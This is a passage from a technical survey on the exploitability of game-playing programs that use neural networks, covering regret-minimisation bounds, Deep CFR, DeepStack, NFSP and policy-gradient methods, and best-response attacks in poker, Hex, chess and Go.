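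Waugh and colleagues' theorem for a whole game requires the estimates to stay within a fixed error at every information set, in every iteration. The regressor minimises the average squared error over its training data, so it can do well on average and still do badly at a few information sets. The training error also doesn't directly measure the error that the theorem limits, because regrets change from one iteration to the next. A regressor that predicted the cumulative regrets perfectly would still have some error on the individual examples.

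Waugh and colleagues prove that exploitability approaches zero if the regressor can eventually represent the true regrets. They don't prove that more computation makes a given regressor able to represent them. They mention that one sufficient remedy is adding a separate feature for each action, which lets the regressor correct any action individually as training goes on. Across a whole game, this amounts to adding a table, which would be too large to store for a very large game.

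They also show that ordinary abstraction is a special case of their method, in which the regressor adds up the regrets of all the information sets in a bucket. If the estimates have a constant bias, the bound on regret keeps a constant term, which in this special case represents the error due to the abstraction. A more flexible regressor can let similar situations influence each other without forcing the program to play them identically, and can change its groupings as the strategies change.

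D'Orazio and colleagues point out that the limit for a whole game is essentially the limit for one decision multiplied by the size of the game. Guaranteeing 1 mbb/g in limit hold'em this way would require $\delta$ to be below about 4 × 10<sup>−34</sup> big blinds at every information set, even with unlimited iterations. As with CFR+, this number mostly reflects the looseness of the proof rather than the accuracy a program needs in practice.

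They also analyse a rule called *softmax*, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its regret. The error term then depends on how far the program's probabilities are from those the exact regrets would give. If the two sets of probabilities differ by a total of 0.01 on average and the largest payoff is 1, the error adds at most 0.02 to the average regret at that decision point. Which rule has the better guarantee depends on how large the cumulative regrets become.

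*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* introduced Deep CFR, which uses neural networks for the same purpose. It samples part of the game tree in each iteration, stores the regrets in a large memory and trains a network to predict them. Its theorem depends on the network's excess error, which is the amount by which its mean squared error on this training data exceeds the lowest that any function could achieve. With high probability, the average regret is below the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of iterations grows. The second is proportional to the number of information sets times the square root of the excess error, and more iterations alone don't reduce it. Larger networks and longer training may well reduce the excess error, but the theorem doesn't bound it.

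### Programs that search during play

DeepStack, the no-limit poker program, computes its strategy during play instead of storing a complete one. Before each action, it uses a version of CFR to solve a small part of the game, starting from the current situation. Where this lookahead stops, a neural network estimates how much each possible hand is worth to each player.

Its guarantee concerns the errors in these estimates. For any subgame at the edge of the lookahead, add up the absolute errors over all the opponent's possible hands, using the equilibrium of the subgame that the estimates match best. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on this sum. If DeepStack solves the game again $d$ times and uses $T$ iterations each time, its exploitability is at most

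$$\frac{(d+1)\,c}{\sqrt{T}}+(2d+1)\,j\,\varepsilon,$$

where $c$ and $j$ are constants that depend on the game and on how the program divides it. The constant $j$ counts the subgames at the edge of the lookahead, since their errors can add up.

More iterations during play shrink the first term. The second term depends on the network, so more iterations with the same network and lookahead don't reduce it. The network's error has to be small in every subgame that the calculation can use, but training minimises the average error. DeepStack's developers solved ten million random situations to train the network used after the fourth community card and one million for the network used after the third. They included situations that good players would seldom reach, because the solver might need values for them. This probably makes the average more relevant to the worst case than an average over ordinary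 play would be.

The two networks had average losses of 0.016 and 0.008 on their training data, and 0.026 and 0.034 on new situations, measured relative to the pot. The second network was trained on a tenth as many examples and did much worse on new situations than on its training data, so more data would probably have helped it. Adding layers reduced the average loss, though the gains were small beyond five layers. These results suggest that more computation can reduce the average error, but they don't show whether it reduces the largest error.

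The program that played also differs from the one in the theorem. To save time, it considers only a few bet sizes when looking ahead. It also carries forward the values the opponent achieves in its simulated play, rather than the best-response values the theorem requires. The developers had no proof that this second change was sound, but in smaller games it generally made the strategies less exploitable, so departing from a theorem's conditions does not necessarily make a program weaker.

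ReBeL, which Noam Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns its values by playing against itself with search. The first part of its theory shows that more search iterations reduce the errors in the learned values for every situation that could arise during play. This result is closer to what the inference from limit hold'em needs, because it links computation to the worst-case error of a learned value function. But the proof replaces the neural network with an idealised memory that returns the latest value computed for each situation. The second part covers play with a network and assumes that the network's error is below some level at every point where the search can stop. Exploitability then shrinks along with that level, but the theorem doesn't show that training will lower the error.

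Martin Schmid and colleagues make the broadest claim, for Student of Games, their program that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. They prove that it converges to perfect play as the available computation and the capacity for approximation increase. Their upper bound on exploitability again has one part that shrinks with more search iterations and another proportional to the value function's largest error at the edge of the search.

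The claim requires computation and the approximation to improve together, so it doesn't show that exploitability shrinks with compute alone. More computation reduces the first part of the bound, and the second part vanishes if the approximation becomes accurate everywhere the search needs it. The proof doesn't establish how large a network that would take or whether ordinary training would find the right parameters. A network with enough capacity to represent good values might still learn bad ones for situations that are rare in its training data.

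The formulas don't prove that programs with neural networks are highly exploitable, because they are all upper limits. The one for CFR+ was too high by a factor of about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> in the only large game where anyone has checked it. With unlimited computation, the theorems guarantee that exploitability goes to zero for CFR+ with a complete table, but for the learned methods they guarantee this only if the approximation error also goes to zero. They assume that it does for the neural networks people actually train.

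### When a rare error matters

A hypothetical example shows why it is difficult to replace a worst-case error with an average. A game has a million positions, and each play consists of a single decision in one of them. An agent plays perfectly in all but one position, where it loses 1 unit, so its average error over the positions is one millionth of a unit.

If chance picks the position with equal probabilities, the agent's exploitability is also one millionth. If the opponent picks it, the exploitability is 1, a million times the average error, because the opponent chooses the bad position every time. So a theorem that bounds exploitability using only the average error, and covers all games of this size, must multiply that error by at least the number of positions, even though that factor is far too large for many of those games.

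In the same example, further training can affect exploitability very differently in the two games. Suppose the agent at first loses 1 unit in each of 100 positions, and more training corrects 99 of them. Exploitability falls by a factor of 100 in the game of chance but stays at 1 in the game where the opponent picks. The average error improves equally in both, so tracking it alone would not reveal the difference.

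Limit hold'em lies between these extremes, because the opponent can steer the betting but can't choose the cards. Suppose a strategy makes a mistake in the last round with only one combination of two private and five community cards. That combination is so rare that even if the mistake cost the full 48 big blinds every time, it would add less than a millionth of 1 mbb/g to exploitability.

A mistake tied to the betting is more dangerous. If a program responds badly to a certain series of raises whatever its cards are, an opponent can try those raises in every hand. But if the program folds or calls early half the time, the opponent can exploit the mistake in only half the hands. A loss of 0.1 big blinds each time would then average 50 mbb/g.

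In Go, the players' moves alone determine which positions arise, without any chance, so the game can be much closer to the case where the opponent picks the positions. But the opponent makes only half of the moves, and can reach a particular position only if the program happens to make the right moves too. A program that always gives the same reply in the same position has little protection, since an opponent who has beaten it once can repeat the whole game. Random choices help somewhat. If the path to a bad position requires ten particular moves from the program, and it makes each with probability ½, the opponent gets there on average only once in 1,024 attempts. But many other paths may lead to the same position, or many positions may have the same weakness.

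The protection that chance gives in poker is also limited when a program uses a neural network. A table can confine a mistake to one information set, but a network may repeat the same mistake across billions of card combinations because its parameters are shared. For example, at least three of the five community cards share a suit in about 37% of deals. If a network played those deals slightly wrong, and a best response could win an extra 0.01 big blinds on average in them, exploitability would rise by 3.7 mbb/g. That is almost four times the total exploitability of Cepheus, even though no single combination of cards contributes a noticeable amount.

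## Neural networks in games small enough to measure exactly

The theorems do not establish how exploitable a trained network is. In games with at most tens of millions of information sets, researchers can measure this directly by querying the network at every decision point and computing an exact best response. They then compare the result with what a tabular program achieves in the same game. These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the network, because the learned program usually also differs from the tabular one in algorithm, training data and budget.

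### Neural fictitious self-play

In *fictitious play*, a method from 1951, each player repeatedly finds a best response to the opponent's average play so far and adds it to their own average. A rock-paper-scissors player who has mostly seen rock would choose paper. When both players learn this way, their averages drift towards an even mixture of the three moves. In any two-player zero-sum game, the averages approach a Nash equilibrium.

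Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced both calculations with neural networks. In their method, *neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP), each agent has a best-response network, which estimates how much each action will earn, and an average network, which outputs action probabilities. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each hand, the agent picks the network it will play with: the best-response network with probability 0.1, otherwise the average network.
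2. The agent stores every decision and its outcome in an experience memory. If it is playing with the best-response network, it also stores the situation and the chosen action in an imitation memory.
3. The best-response network trains on the experience memory. Its estimate for an action should equal the reward that followed plus its highest estimate at the agent's next decision.
4. The average network trains to predict the actions in the imitation memory.

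The best-response network almost always takes the action it rates highest. The average network mixes actions because the best-response network's preferred action changes during training. The imitation memory therefore has to represent the whole of training. Once it is full, new entries replace old ones at random, so that every past decision has the same chance of being kept. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent decisions instead, training diverged.

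In Leduc hold'em, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 chips per hand. A tabular version of fictitious play typically needed about 1,000 passes through the whole game to reach the same level. A player who acts at random has an exploitability of 2.37, according to *BluffJAX*, a library of games for research (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026). Differences in convention could change the ratio of that figure to NFSP's by a factor of two. Lockhart and colleagues note that NFSP took about a million iterations to reach 0.08, so its exploitability was probably still falling slowly near the end.

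Larger networks consistently did better in this test, with all other settings unchanged. But even the network that Heinrich and Silver used for tuning, which had one hidden layer of 64 units, had about 2,200 adjustable parameters. A table for Leduc hold'em has at most 1,872 free numbers, because each of its 936 rows holds at most three probabilities that add up to 1. The network was no smaller than the table it replaced, so the gains from size may reflect easier training as much as a greater capacity to represent strategies.

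Heinrich and Silver also ran tabular fictitious play with deliberate errors. In one test they updated the average with a constant step size, so that old strategies gradually faded from it, and exploitability appeared to level off. In another they added noise to the best responses. Exploitability was higher with more noise, but it kept falling at every noise level they tried. So exploitability can level off even without a neural network, and inaccurate best responses don't necessarily make it do so.

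An ordinary deep Q-learning agent, which has no network for its average strategy, stayed highly exploitable in Leduc hold'em. It learned a deterministic strategy, and its average behaviour did not approach an equilibrium either. Heinrich and Silver attributed this to the training data, which came from a narrow and abruptly changing range of situations.

They then trained NFSP on full limit hold'em. The networks had four hidden layers and about 1.9 million weights, and the imitation memory held 30 million decisions. If information sets that differ only in how the suits are labeled are counted as one, there was one weight for every 7 million information sets and one stored decision for every 460,000. NFSP lost to the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition by 52.1 ± 8.5, 17.4 ± 9.0 and 13.6 ± 9.2 mbb/g.

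These are good results for a program that started with no knowledge of poker, but they are weak evidence about its exploitability. The version that played these matches always took the average strategy's most probable action. Against SmooCT, one of the three programs, this deterministic version lost about 20 mbb/g during training, while the average strategy lost about 50. But the theory of fictitious play is about the average strategy, and a deterministic player reveals information about its cards with every bet. Always taking the most probable action may well have made the program more exploitable, even though it improved the match results.

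The imitation memory in this experiment also gave more weight to recent decisions, which corresponds roughly to the constant step size that made the tabular curve level off. If NFSP's exploitability in limit hold'em did stop falling, the cause could have been this setting rather than the network's size.

### Deep CFR and its relatives

Deep CFR applies networks to regrets instead of best responses. Each player has a network that estimates regrets, and each iteration goes as follows:

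1. The program plays through a sample of hands for one player. At that player's decisions it tries every action. At the opponent's decisions and at the deals, it follows one randomly chosen branch.
2. At each of the player's decisions, it computes how much better or worse each action did than the current mixture, and stores these regrets in a memory together with the iteration number.
3. At each of the opponent's decisions, it stores the opponent's current action probabilities in a separate memory.
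4. It trains a new regret network from scratch on all the regrets in the player's memory, giving later iterations more weight. Regret matching turns the new network's estimates into the player's next strategy.

After the last iteration, one more network trains on the stored action probabilities. This network represents the average strategy, which is the one the program plays.

The regret network predicts an average over iterations, not a running total, so it does not have to predict ever larger numbers. Regret matching is unaffected because it uses only the proportions between regrets, so 10 and 30 give the same probabilities as 1,000 and 3,000. Unlike CFR+, Deep CFR has no table of regrets to correct, so its play at decision points that its samples never reached comes entirely from generalisation.

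Reddi and colleagues tested Deep CFR in Leduc hold'em and in Kuhn poker, which has three cards, a single bet and 12 information sets. Deep CFR came close to an equilibrium in Kuhn poker but did poorly in Leduc hold'em. For comparison, random play in Kuhn poker has an exploitability of 0.458 chips per hand, the average of what a best response wins against it in the first seat (1/2) and the second (5/12).

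They suggest that cutting off Leduc's shallow game tree may magnify the errors of function approximation. Small networks and limited training are simpler possible explanations. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the listed settings are 50 iterations of 100 sampled hands each, although the main text gives 100 iterations. The other learning algorithms in the comparison trained on 10 million samples.

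The input may have been an even bigger problem. In *BluffJAX*, the description of a Leduc situation contains the player's card, the community card and how many chips each player has put in, but not the order of the bets. If the stakes are the usual ones (an ante of 1, raises of 2 in the first round and 4 in the second, and at most two raises per round), the first round has six decision points for each private card but only three different chip counts, and the second has 30 decision points for each pair of cards but only eight chip counts. Counting cards of equal rank as one, that makes 18 + 270 = 288 information sets but only 9 + 72 = 81 different inputs.

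A player therefore can't tell whether they bet and the opponent called in the first round, or the opponent bet and they called. If Deep CFR used this input, it had to treat the two cases alike, as an abstraction does with the hands it merges. More training or a larger network would not have removed that restriction. The result is a reason to check the set-up, and only weak evidence about the limits of networks.

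It also doesn't show the limits of Deep CFR in larger games. Deep CFR's developers also tried it on flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. Lockhart and colleagues counted Deep CFR among the methods that had shown promise in medium-sized poker games.

Trying every action at a decision requires a simulator that can return to an earlier point in the hand. Later methods learn from complete games instead, which creates new difficulties. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these methods. One of them, DREAM, gives rare lines of play more weight to correct for how seldom they come up. If a line comes up once in a thousand games, its result counts a thousand times. The average is right, but a network has to learn it from 999 zeros and one very large number, and this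 gets harder in games with many moves.

To avoid these weights, ESCHER has to collect data with a player that chooses moves at random. On a board with nine cells, such a player makes any particular sequence of three moves only once in 504 games on average. Much of the data therefore comes from situations that a sensible player would never enter, and little comes from the relevant ones. Self-play usually has the opposite problem of producing too little data from unusual situations.

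### Removing the sampling

Exploitability descent comes closer to isolating the network's effect. In each iteration of the experiment by Lockhart and colleagues, the program evaluated the network at every state of the game and trained it against an exact best response, which did not share the network's errors.

In Leduc hold'em, the network reached an exploitability of 0.08 after 100,000 iterations, a tenth as many as NFSP needed. This figure is the sum over both players, so the usual average would be 0.04. The iteration counts are only loosely comparable, because NFSP learns from sampled hands and never computes an exact best response, so each of its iterations takes much less compute.

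In the two games where the network did better than the tabular form of the method, it also did better than CFR and tabular fictitious play after the same number of iterations. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are inherently more exploitable than tables. The network's progress was more erratic, though, as one would expect when each adjustment affects many decision points at once.

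Lockhart and colleagues tried one to five hidden layers with 64, 128 or 256 units each, along with several learning rates and penalties on large weights. They plotted only the best combination for each game, so the experiment doesn't show how exploitability depends on network size. All four games are also small enough for a network to have far more parameters than the game has information sets.

### Games with millions of information sets

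Rudolph and colleagues argue that success in a game like Leduc depends on learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations. In a large game, a network has to play well in a vast number of situations it has never seen. They therefore wrote software to compute exact exploitability in five much larger games.

One is liar's dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players take turns making higher and higher claims about all four dice. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and of Hex on a 3 × 3 board in which players can't see each other's pieces. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A player who picks an occupied cell tries again in the ordinary version and loses their turn in the *abrupt* version.

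The software represents a strategy by the probability that a player makes each possible sequence of their own moves. If $x$ and $y$ are lists of these probabilities for the two players, the first player's average result is $x^\top A y$, where $A$ contains the payoffs. For a fixed $y$, the product $Ay$ gives the value of each of the first player's sequences, and a single backward pass through the decision points finds the best response. This representation is about a thousand times smaller than the full game tree. Computing a best response in the four board games took 27 to 47 seconds on a 24-core processor, whereas the usual OpenSpiel routine ran out of memory.

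The table gives exploitability in the board games after 512 iterations of several tabular methods. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Game | Information sets | Fictitious play | CFR | Best tabular method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 |
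| Abrupt dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0006 |

Rudolph and colleagues used these games to test a suspicion about *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network's parameters directly so that actions that turn out well become more likely. The best known is PPO. Researchers had generally considered such methods unsuitable for games with hidden information, because in plain self-play each player keeps chasing the other's latest strategy. But a related method, *magnetic mirror descent*, had done well. At each decision, it moves from the current strategy $\pi_t$ to the one that maximises

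$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term favours actions that earn more. The second keeps the strategy close to a reference strategy $\rho$, such as choosing at random, and the third limits the size of each step. PPO has counterparts to all three terms, so Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had tuned it badly, in particular by giving it too little incentive to mix its actions.

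They compared magnetic mirror descent, PPO and another policy-gradient method, PPG, with four methods designed for games: NFSP, ESCHER, R-NaD (used in a program that plays the board game Stratego at expert level), and PSRO, which builds up a pool of best responses and mixes them. Each method trained a network with three layers of 512 units for 10 million steps. For every game and method, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times each, for a total of 7,000 runs.

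The policy-gradient methods performed about as well as each other, and none of the four specialised methods outperformed them. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO in most of them. NFSP and R-NaD matched or nearly matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases. When the trained programs played each other, their ranking was similar to their ranking by exploitability, so match results would not have been misleading here.

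The networks were still much more exploitable than the best tabular policies. While checking their implementation, Rudolph and colleagues estimated the exploitability of magnetic mirror descent after 10 million steps at about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex, more than 300 times the values that the best tabular methods had reached. These estimates presumably come from play against trained opponents, so the true values may be higher. An exploitability of 0.20 means that a best response would win about 60% of games if there are no draws.

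Tabular fictitious play, however, reached 0.10 and 0.19 in the same two games, hardly better than the networks. Changing the tabular algorithm therefore made about as much difference as replacing the best tabular method with a network. The slowness of fictitious play, even when it stores everything exactly, also helps explain the poor results of NFSP, which approximates it.

### Limits of networks or limits of training

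Ten million steps is a small number relative to the size of abrupt dark Hex, which has 27.3 million information sets. Training could have visited at most 37% of them, and it surely visited far fewer because some come up repeatedly. A tabular solver updates every information set in each of its 512 iterations. Rudolph and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, the exploitability of all the methods seemed to keep falling beyond 10 million steps.

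The 7,000 network runs took over 345,000 CPU hours, or about 49 hours each on average. If one tabular iteration takes about as long as one best response, 512 iterations would take 90 to 160 core-hours, perhaps two or three times as much as a network run. That seems far too little to explain a 300-fold difference in exploitability. Per information set, the average network run used 3 to 15 times as much processor time as Cepheus did. In these games, a table makes much better use of computation than a network does, as long as the table fits in memory and the rules are available for going through the whole game.

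This doesn't show where the networks' curves would eventually end. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has a little over half a million weights between those layers, or one for every 10 to 50 information sets in these games. It therefore has to compress the strategy, unlike in Leduc hold'em, and that might keep exploitability above zero. But PSRO found exact equilibria in some runs on ordinary dark Hex, with several different settings, so using networks evidently doesn't rule out zero exploitability in a game with 6 million information sets.

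Dark Hex is an unusually easy case, though. The first player can always win without mixing actions, so their strategy only has to be right in situations that can arise when they follow it. The second player loses against perfect play whatever they do, so their strategy can't be exploitable. The other games require mixing, and PSRO had no comparable success in them.

Tuning can also create a lower limit on exploitability that looks like a limit of the network. If magnetic mirror descent uses random play as its reference, then once its strategy stops changing, the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{q(a)/\alpha}$. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0. With $\alpha=0.5$, the player still chooses the worse action 12% of the time, however long training continues. With $\alpha=0.1$, this falls to 0.005%. A high $\alpha$ stabilises training, but the researcher has to lower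 it at some point to get close to an equilibrium.

For years, researchers included PPO in comparisons mainly as a weak baseline, and its poor results seemed to confirm that such methods could not cope with hidden information. With better settings, it did at least as well as the methods designed to replace it. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER or R-NaD might also do better with other settings, since their search varied each setting only within a limited range of its default. In *BluffJAX*, PPO's strategies again tended to cycle in Kuhn and Leduc poker, perhaps because Reddi and colleagues seem to have run it without any bonus for mixing actions.

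Some errors remain even when a network has plenty of capacity. This happens with LAMIR, the program that learns abstractions in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*. Like ReBeL and Student of Games, LAMIR solves part of the game before each decision, but it uses a learned model of the game instead of written rules.

In a five-card version of Goofspiel, at most 30 information sets share a public situation, and LAMIR had enough groups to give each information set its own. After 100,000 training games, LAMIR was less exploitable than an R-NaD network trained alongside it for the same number of games, but its exploitability was still above zero. The paper attributes the remaining exploitability mainly to errors in the learned model's reward predictions.

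More search would not remove such errors, because more CFR+ iterations only bring the program closer to the equilibrium of the learned game. If every predicted payoff is within $\delta$ of the true one and everything else in the model is correct, an exact equilibrium of the learned game can still fall short of the real game's value by up to $2\delta$, because the value of the game may be wrong by $\delta$ and so may the strategy's result against its best response. Only better predictions reduce this limit, and the experiment did not test how quickly predictions improve with more training or larger networks.

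LAMIR also beat R-NaD between 54% and 80% of the time in larger versions of Goofspiel. But those games are too large for anyone to tell whether its exploitability also fell.

The missing experiment would change only the network's size and the length of training, each over several orders of magnitude, and measure exploitability throughout. A single curve is easy to misread. Suppose one hypothetical program's exploitability is $0.05+10/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, so it never falls below 0.05, while another's is proportional to $T^{-0.2}$ and approaches zero.

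| Steps | With a limit of 0.05 | Without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.051 | 0.024 |

The two programs look the same at 10,000 and at a million steps, and both seem to be levelling off. The difference between them appears only in a run a hundred times longer. For limit hold'em, Burch could fit a slope to a curve that fell to 1 mbb/g, but none of these studies gives a comparable slope for a network.

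The small games give little reason to think that the networks themselves cause the remaining exploitability. In Leduc hold'em, the networks have as many parameters as they could need, and the choice of algorithm, input and settings accounts for much of the difference between results. In the games with millions of information sets, either the networks or their training could be responsible, but the evidence best supports the view that training was too short and too inefficient, since exploitability was still falling when it stopped.

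### A test in limit hold'em itself

None of these five studies measured the exact exploitability of a network in full limit hold'em, although that would be the most direct comparison with Cepheus. A network can supply all the probabilities that the 2011 best-response method needs. Heinrich and Silver had a suitable network in 2016 but published only its match results.

The computation looks manageable. Each query to a network the size of NFSP's takes about 3.7 million arithmetic operations, two for every weight. Querying it at all 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup> information sets would take about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or six days on a single GPU that sustains 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Computing the best response would take another 76 days of processor time, which many processors can share. The method also handles one public state at a time, so the GPU could process hundreds of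 hands at once.

The method relies on suit symmetry, but a network doesn't automatically play hands the same way when they differ only in their suits. The tester could relabel the suits in a standard order before each query, which makes the program symmetrical but changes it slightly. Without relabeling, the test would need 23 times as many queries and take about 140 GPU-days. Programs that search before every action would take far more compute to test, since each query would involve solving part of the game.

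Limit hold'em would also provide better reference points than any of the smaller games. CFR-BR reached an exploitability of about 61 mbb/g with a table of 57 million information sets and 37 mbb/g with 5.8 billion. If a network with 2 million weights got below 61 mbb/g, it would have learned regularities in the game that the best buckets of the time did not capture.

The test could also separate what a network can represent from what it learns through self-play. CFR+ is open source, so someone with enough storage could recompute a near-perfect strategy and train networks of different sizes to copy it, then train other networks of the same sizes by self-play. If the copies' exploitability came close to 1 mbb/g while the self-taught networks stayed at 100 mbb/g, the problem would be the training. If the copies also stayed at 100 mbb/g, the result would be harder to interpret, because imitation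 minimises average error, and a network with a low average error can still play badly at the decision points that a best response exploits. The tester would then have to train the same networks directly against best responses, as CFR-BR does with a table, before concluding that they were too small.

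## Trained opponents in games too large to measure

Nobody can compute a best response to a program that plays no-limit hold'em, Stratego or Go. Researchers instead design or train an opponent against one particular program and let the two play. No opponent can win more on average than a best response would, so the opponent's average winnings above the value of the game are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

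A failed attack is very weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit, because the attacker may have been too weak. This makes the inference from limit hold'em hard to confirm, since it implies that attacks on programs given more computation should fail.

A trained attacker can fail just because of its settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which studies learning agents in general rather than poker or board games, tested six defences against 432 versions of one learned attack that differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence had little overlap with the strongest 5% against another. A researcher who reused the settings that had beaten an older program could easily conclude, wrongly, that a newer one was safe.

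### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response* (LBR), an opponent that needs no training but does need the program's action probabilities for every hand the program might hold.

LBR first treats every hand the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, LBR multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with that hand. If the program raises 80% of the time with a pair of aces and 10% with a weak hand, a raise makes the aces eight times as likely as before, relative to the weak hand.

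LBR then picks its own action by assuming that neither player will bet again after it. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the amount needed to call, and $w$ the chance of winning if the hand is played to the end. Compared with folding, calling is worth

$$wP-(1-w)c.$$

If LBR bets $a$ more than it needs to call, let $f$ be the probability that the program folds and $w'$ the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The bet is then worth

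$$fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\big].$$

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and LBR has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 big blinds. If the program would fold to a bet of 10 with probability 0.6, and LBR would beat the remaining hands 25% of the time, betting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (5 − 7.5) = 5, so LBR bets.

The table gives LBR's average winnings in mbb/g, as reported in *DeepStack*. The columns differ in the bets LBR could make. Hyperborean, Slumbot and Act1 are competition programs that use abstractions. Full Cards is an experimental program that keeps all card information but models only pot-sized and all-in bets.

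| Program | No bets | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, second round only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 983 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 1,227 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 847 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 | 1,008 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 | −602 |

All three competition programs lost more than 3 big blinds per hand in at least one setting, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, the top three programs had been less than 24 mbb/g apart in their matches against each other. Most of the losses also occurred when LBR used only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs' abstractions nearly always included. Lisý and Bowling therefore blame most of the exploitability they found on merging cards rather than on leaving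 out bet sizes.

LBR can also greatly underestimate exploitability. With 200 big blinds at stake, a player who always calls loses about 50 big blinds per hand to a best response, which waits for all the cards and then bets everything if it is more likely to win than lose. LBR won 34 when it could bet in every round, because it went all-in as soon as it was the favourite, and 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds. Similarly, against Hyperborean 2014, it won 4,675 mbb/g with 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds but only 574 when it could use them in all four. Extra options can't reduce a true best response's winnings, because it could ignore them.

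Full Cards shows that a program can be exploitable even when an attack on it fails. LBR lost 536 mbb/g when it used only the bets included in Full Cards' solution, but a full best response restricted to the same bets won 90 mbb/g. With other bet sizes, LBR won 2,403 mbb/g, because Full Cards had to treat each of those bets as one in its solution. The program had taken about 14 processor-years to solve and nearly 2 terabytes to store.

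So DeepStack could be somewhat exploitable even though LBR lost to it in every setting. The comparison with Full Cards is more informative than the losses. Using the same 56 bet sizes, LBR won 2,403 mbb/g from Full Cards but lost 775 mbb/g to DeepStack. DeepStack solves the game again from the actual bet instead of mapping it to a familiar one, so it seems to have fixed the weakness that LBR exploited in Full Cards, or at least made it much smaller. Its developers say only that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search than LBR.

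### An opponent that learns

LBR relies on a rule of thumb that makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a neural network in a method called *approximate best response* (ABR), which works in almost any two-player zero-sum game. ABR plays many games against one fixed program. Before each move it searches ahead, using that program's action probabilities to predict its replies, and its network learns from the results which moves and positions are promising. In games with hidden information, ABR has no access to the hidden cards or dice, so it samples them according to how likely they are given the program's play so far.

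In small games, the group could compare ABR's winnings with those of an exact best response. Against random play in Leduc hold'em, ABR won 99.6% of the maximum possible amount when it stored its estimates in a table and 86% when it used a network. Against a trained agent that was even more exploitable than random play, ABR with a network won 93%. In liar's dice, ABR with a network won 94% and 97%.

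They also tested three simple players in hold'em. ABR won the full amount from a player who always folds, 99% from one who acts at random, and 69% from one who always calls. Against the same players, in the same order, LBR won 99.7%, 65% and 99%. LBR did better than ABR only against the calling player, because LBR's rule of thumb assumes that the opponent always calls. The paper is inconsistent about whether this was limit or no-limit hold'em, but the numbers fit limit better. The calling player's reported loss is 2.33 big blinds over both seats, far below the 50 per hand that Lisý and Bowling calculated for no-limit.

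In larger games, Timbers and colleagues trained their own versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, and attacked them. In chess, ABR learned to exploit a version trained for 50,000 steps but failed against versions trained for 100,000 or more. The researchers think ABR failed because it never won a game at the start and so had nothing to learn from. If so, its failure isn't evidence that exploitability fell with training. The finished chess agent wasn't hard to beat either, since it could defeat the standard program Stockfish at level 5 but not at higher levels.

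Wang and colleagues report that in Go, ABR won about 90% of games against an agent without search and 65% against one that searched 800 steps per move. The exploit took much longer to learn when the agent searched more. It was also somewhat artificial. ABR kept playing until the board was nearly full, and when both sides passed, the computer rules counted dead stones that human players would have removed. Until the end, the agent predicted that it would win. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it had seen such boards only early in its training and had since forgotten how they were scored.

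Training an exploiter takes a lot of compute. For the large games, it took 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day. In Leduc hold'em, an exact best response takes 30 millionths of a second to compute, while approximate best response (ABR) needs 150 seconds.

In chess and Go, a deterministic program with one losing line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since an opponent can repeat that line every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it finds an exploit, which can distinguish the two programs.

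### Recent poker and Stratego programs

Newer programs for these games have strong match records, but there is less evidence about their exploitability. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial no-limit program that combines deep learning with equilibrium computation during play. In 2022 the program beat Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The company's researchers claim that the program's exploitability is close to zero.

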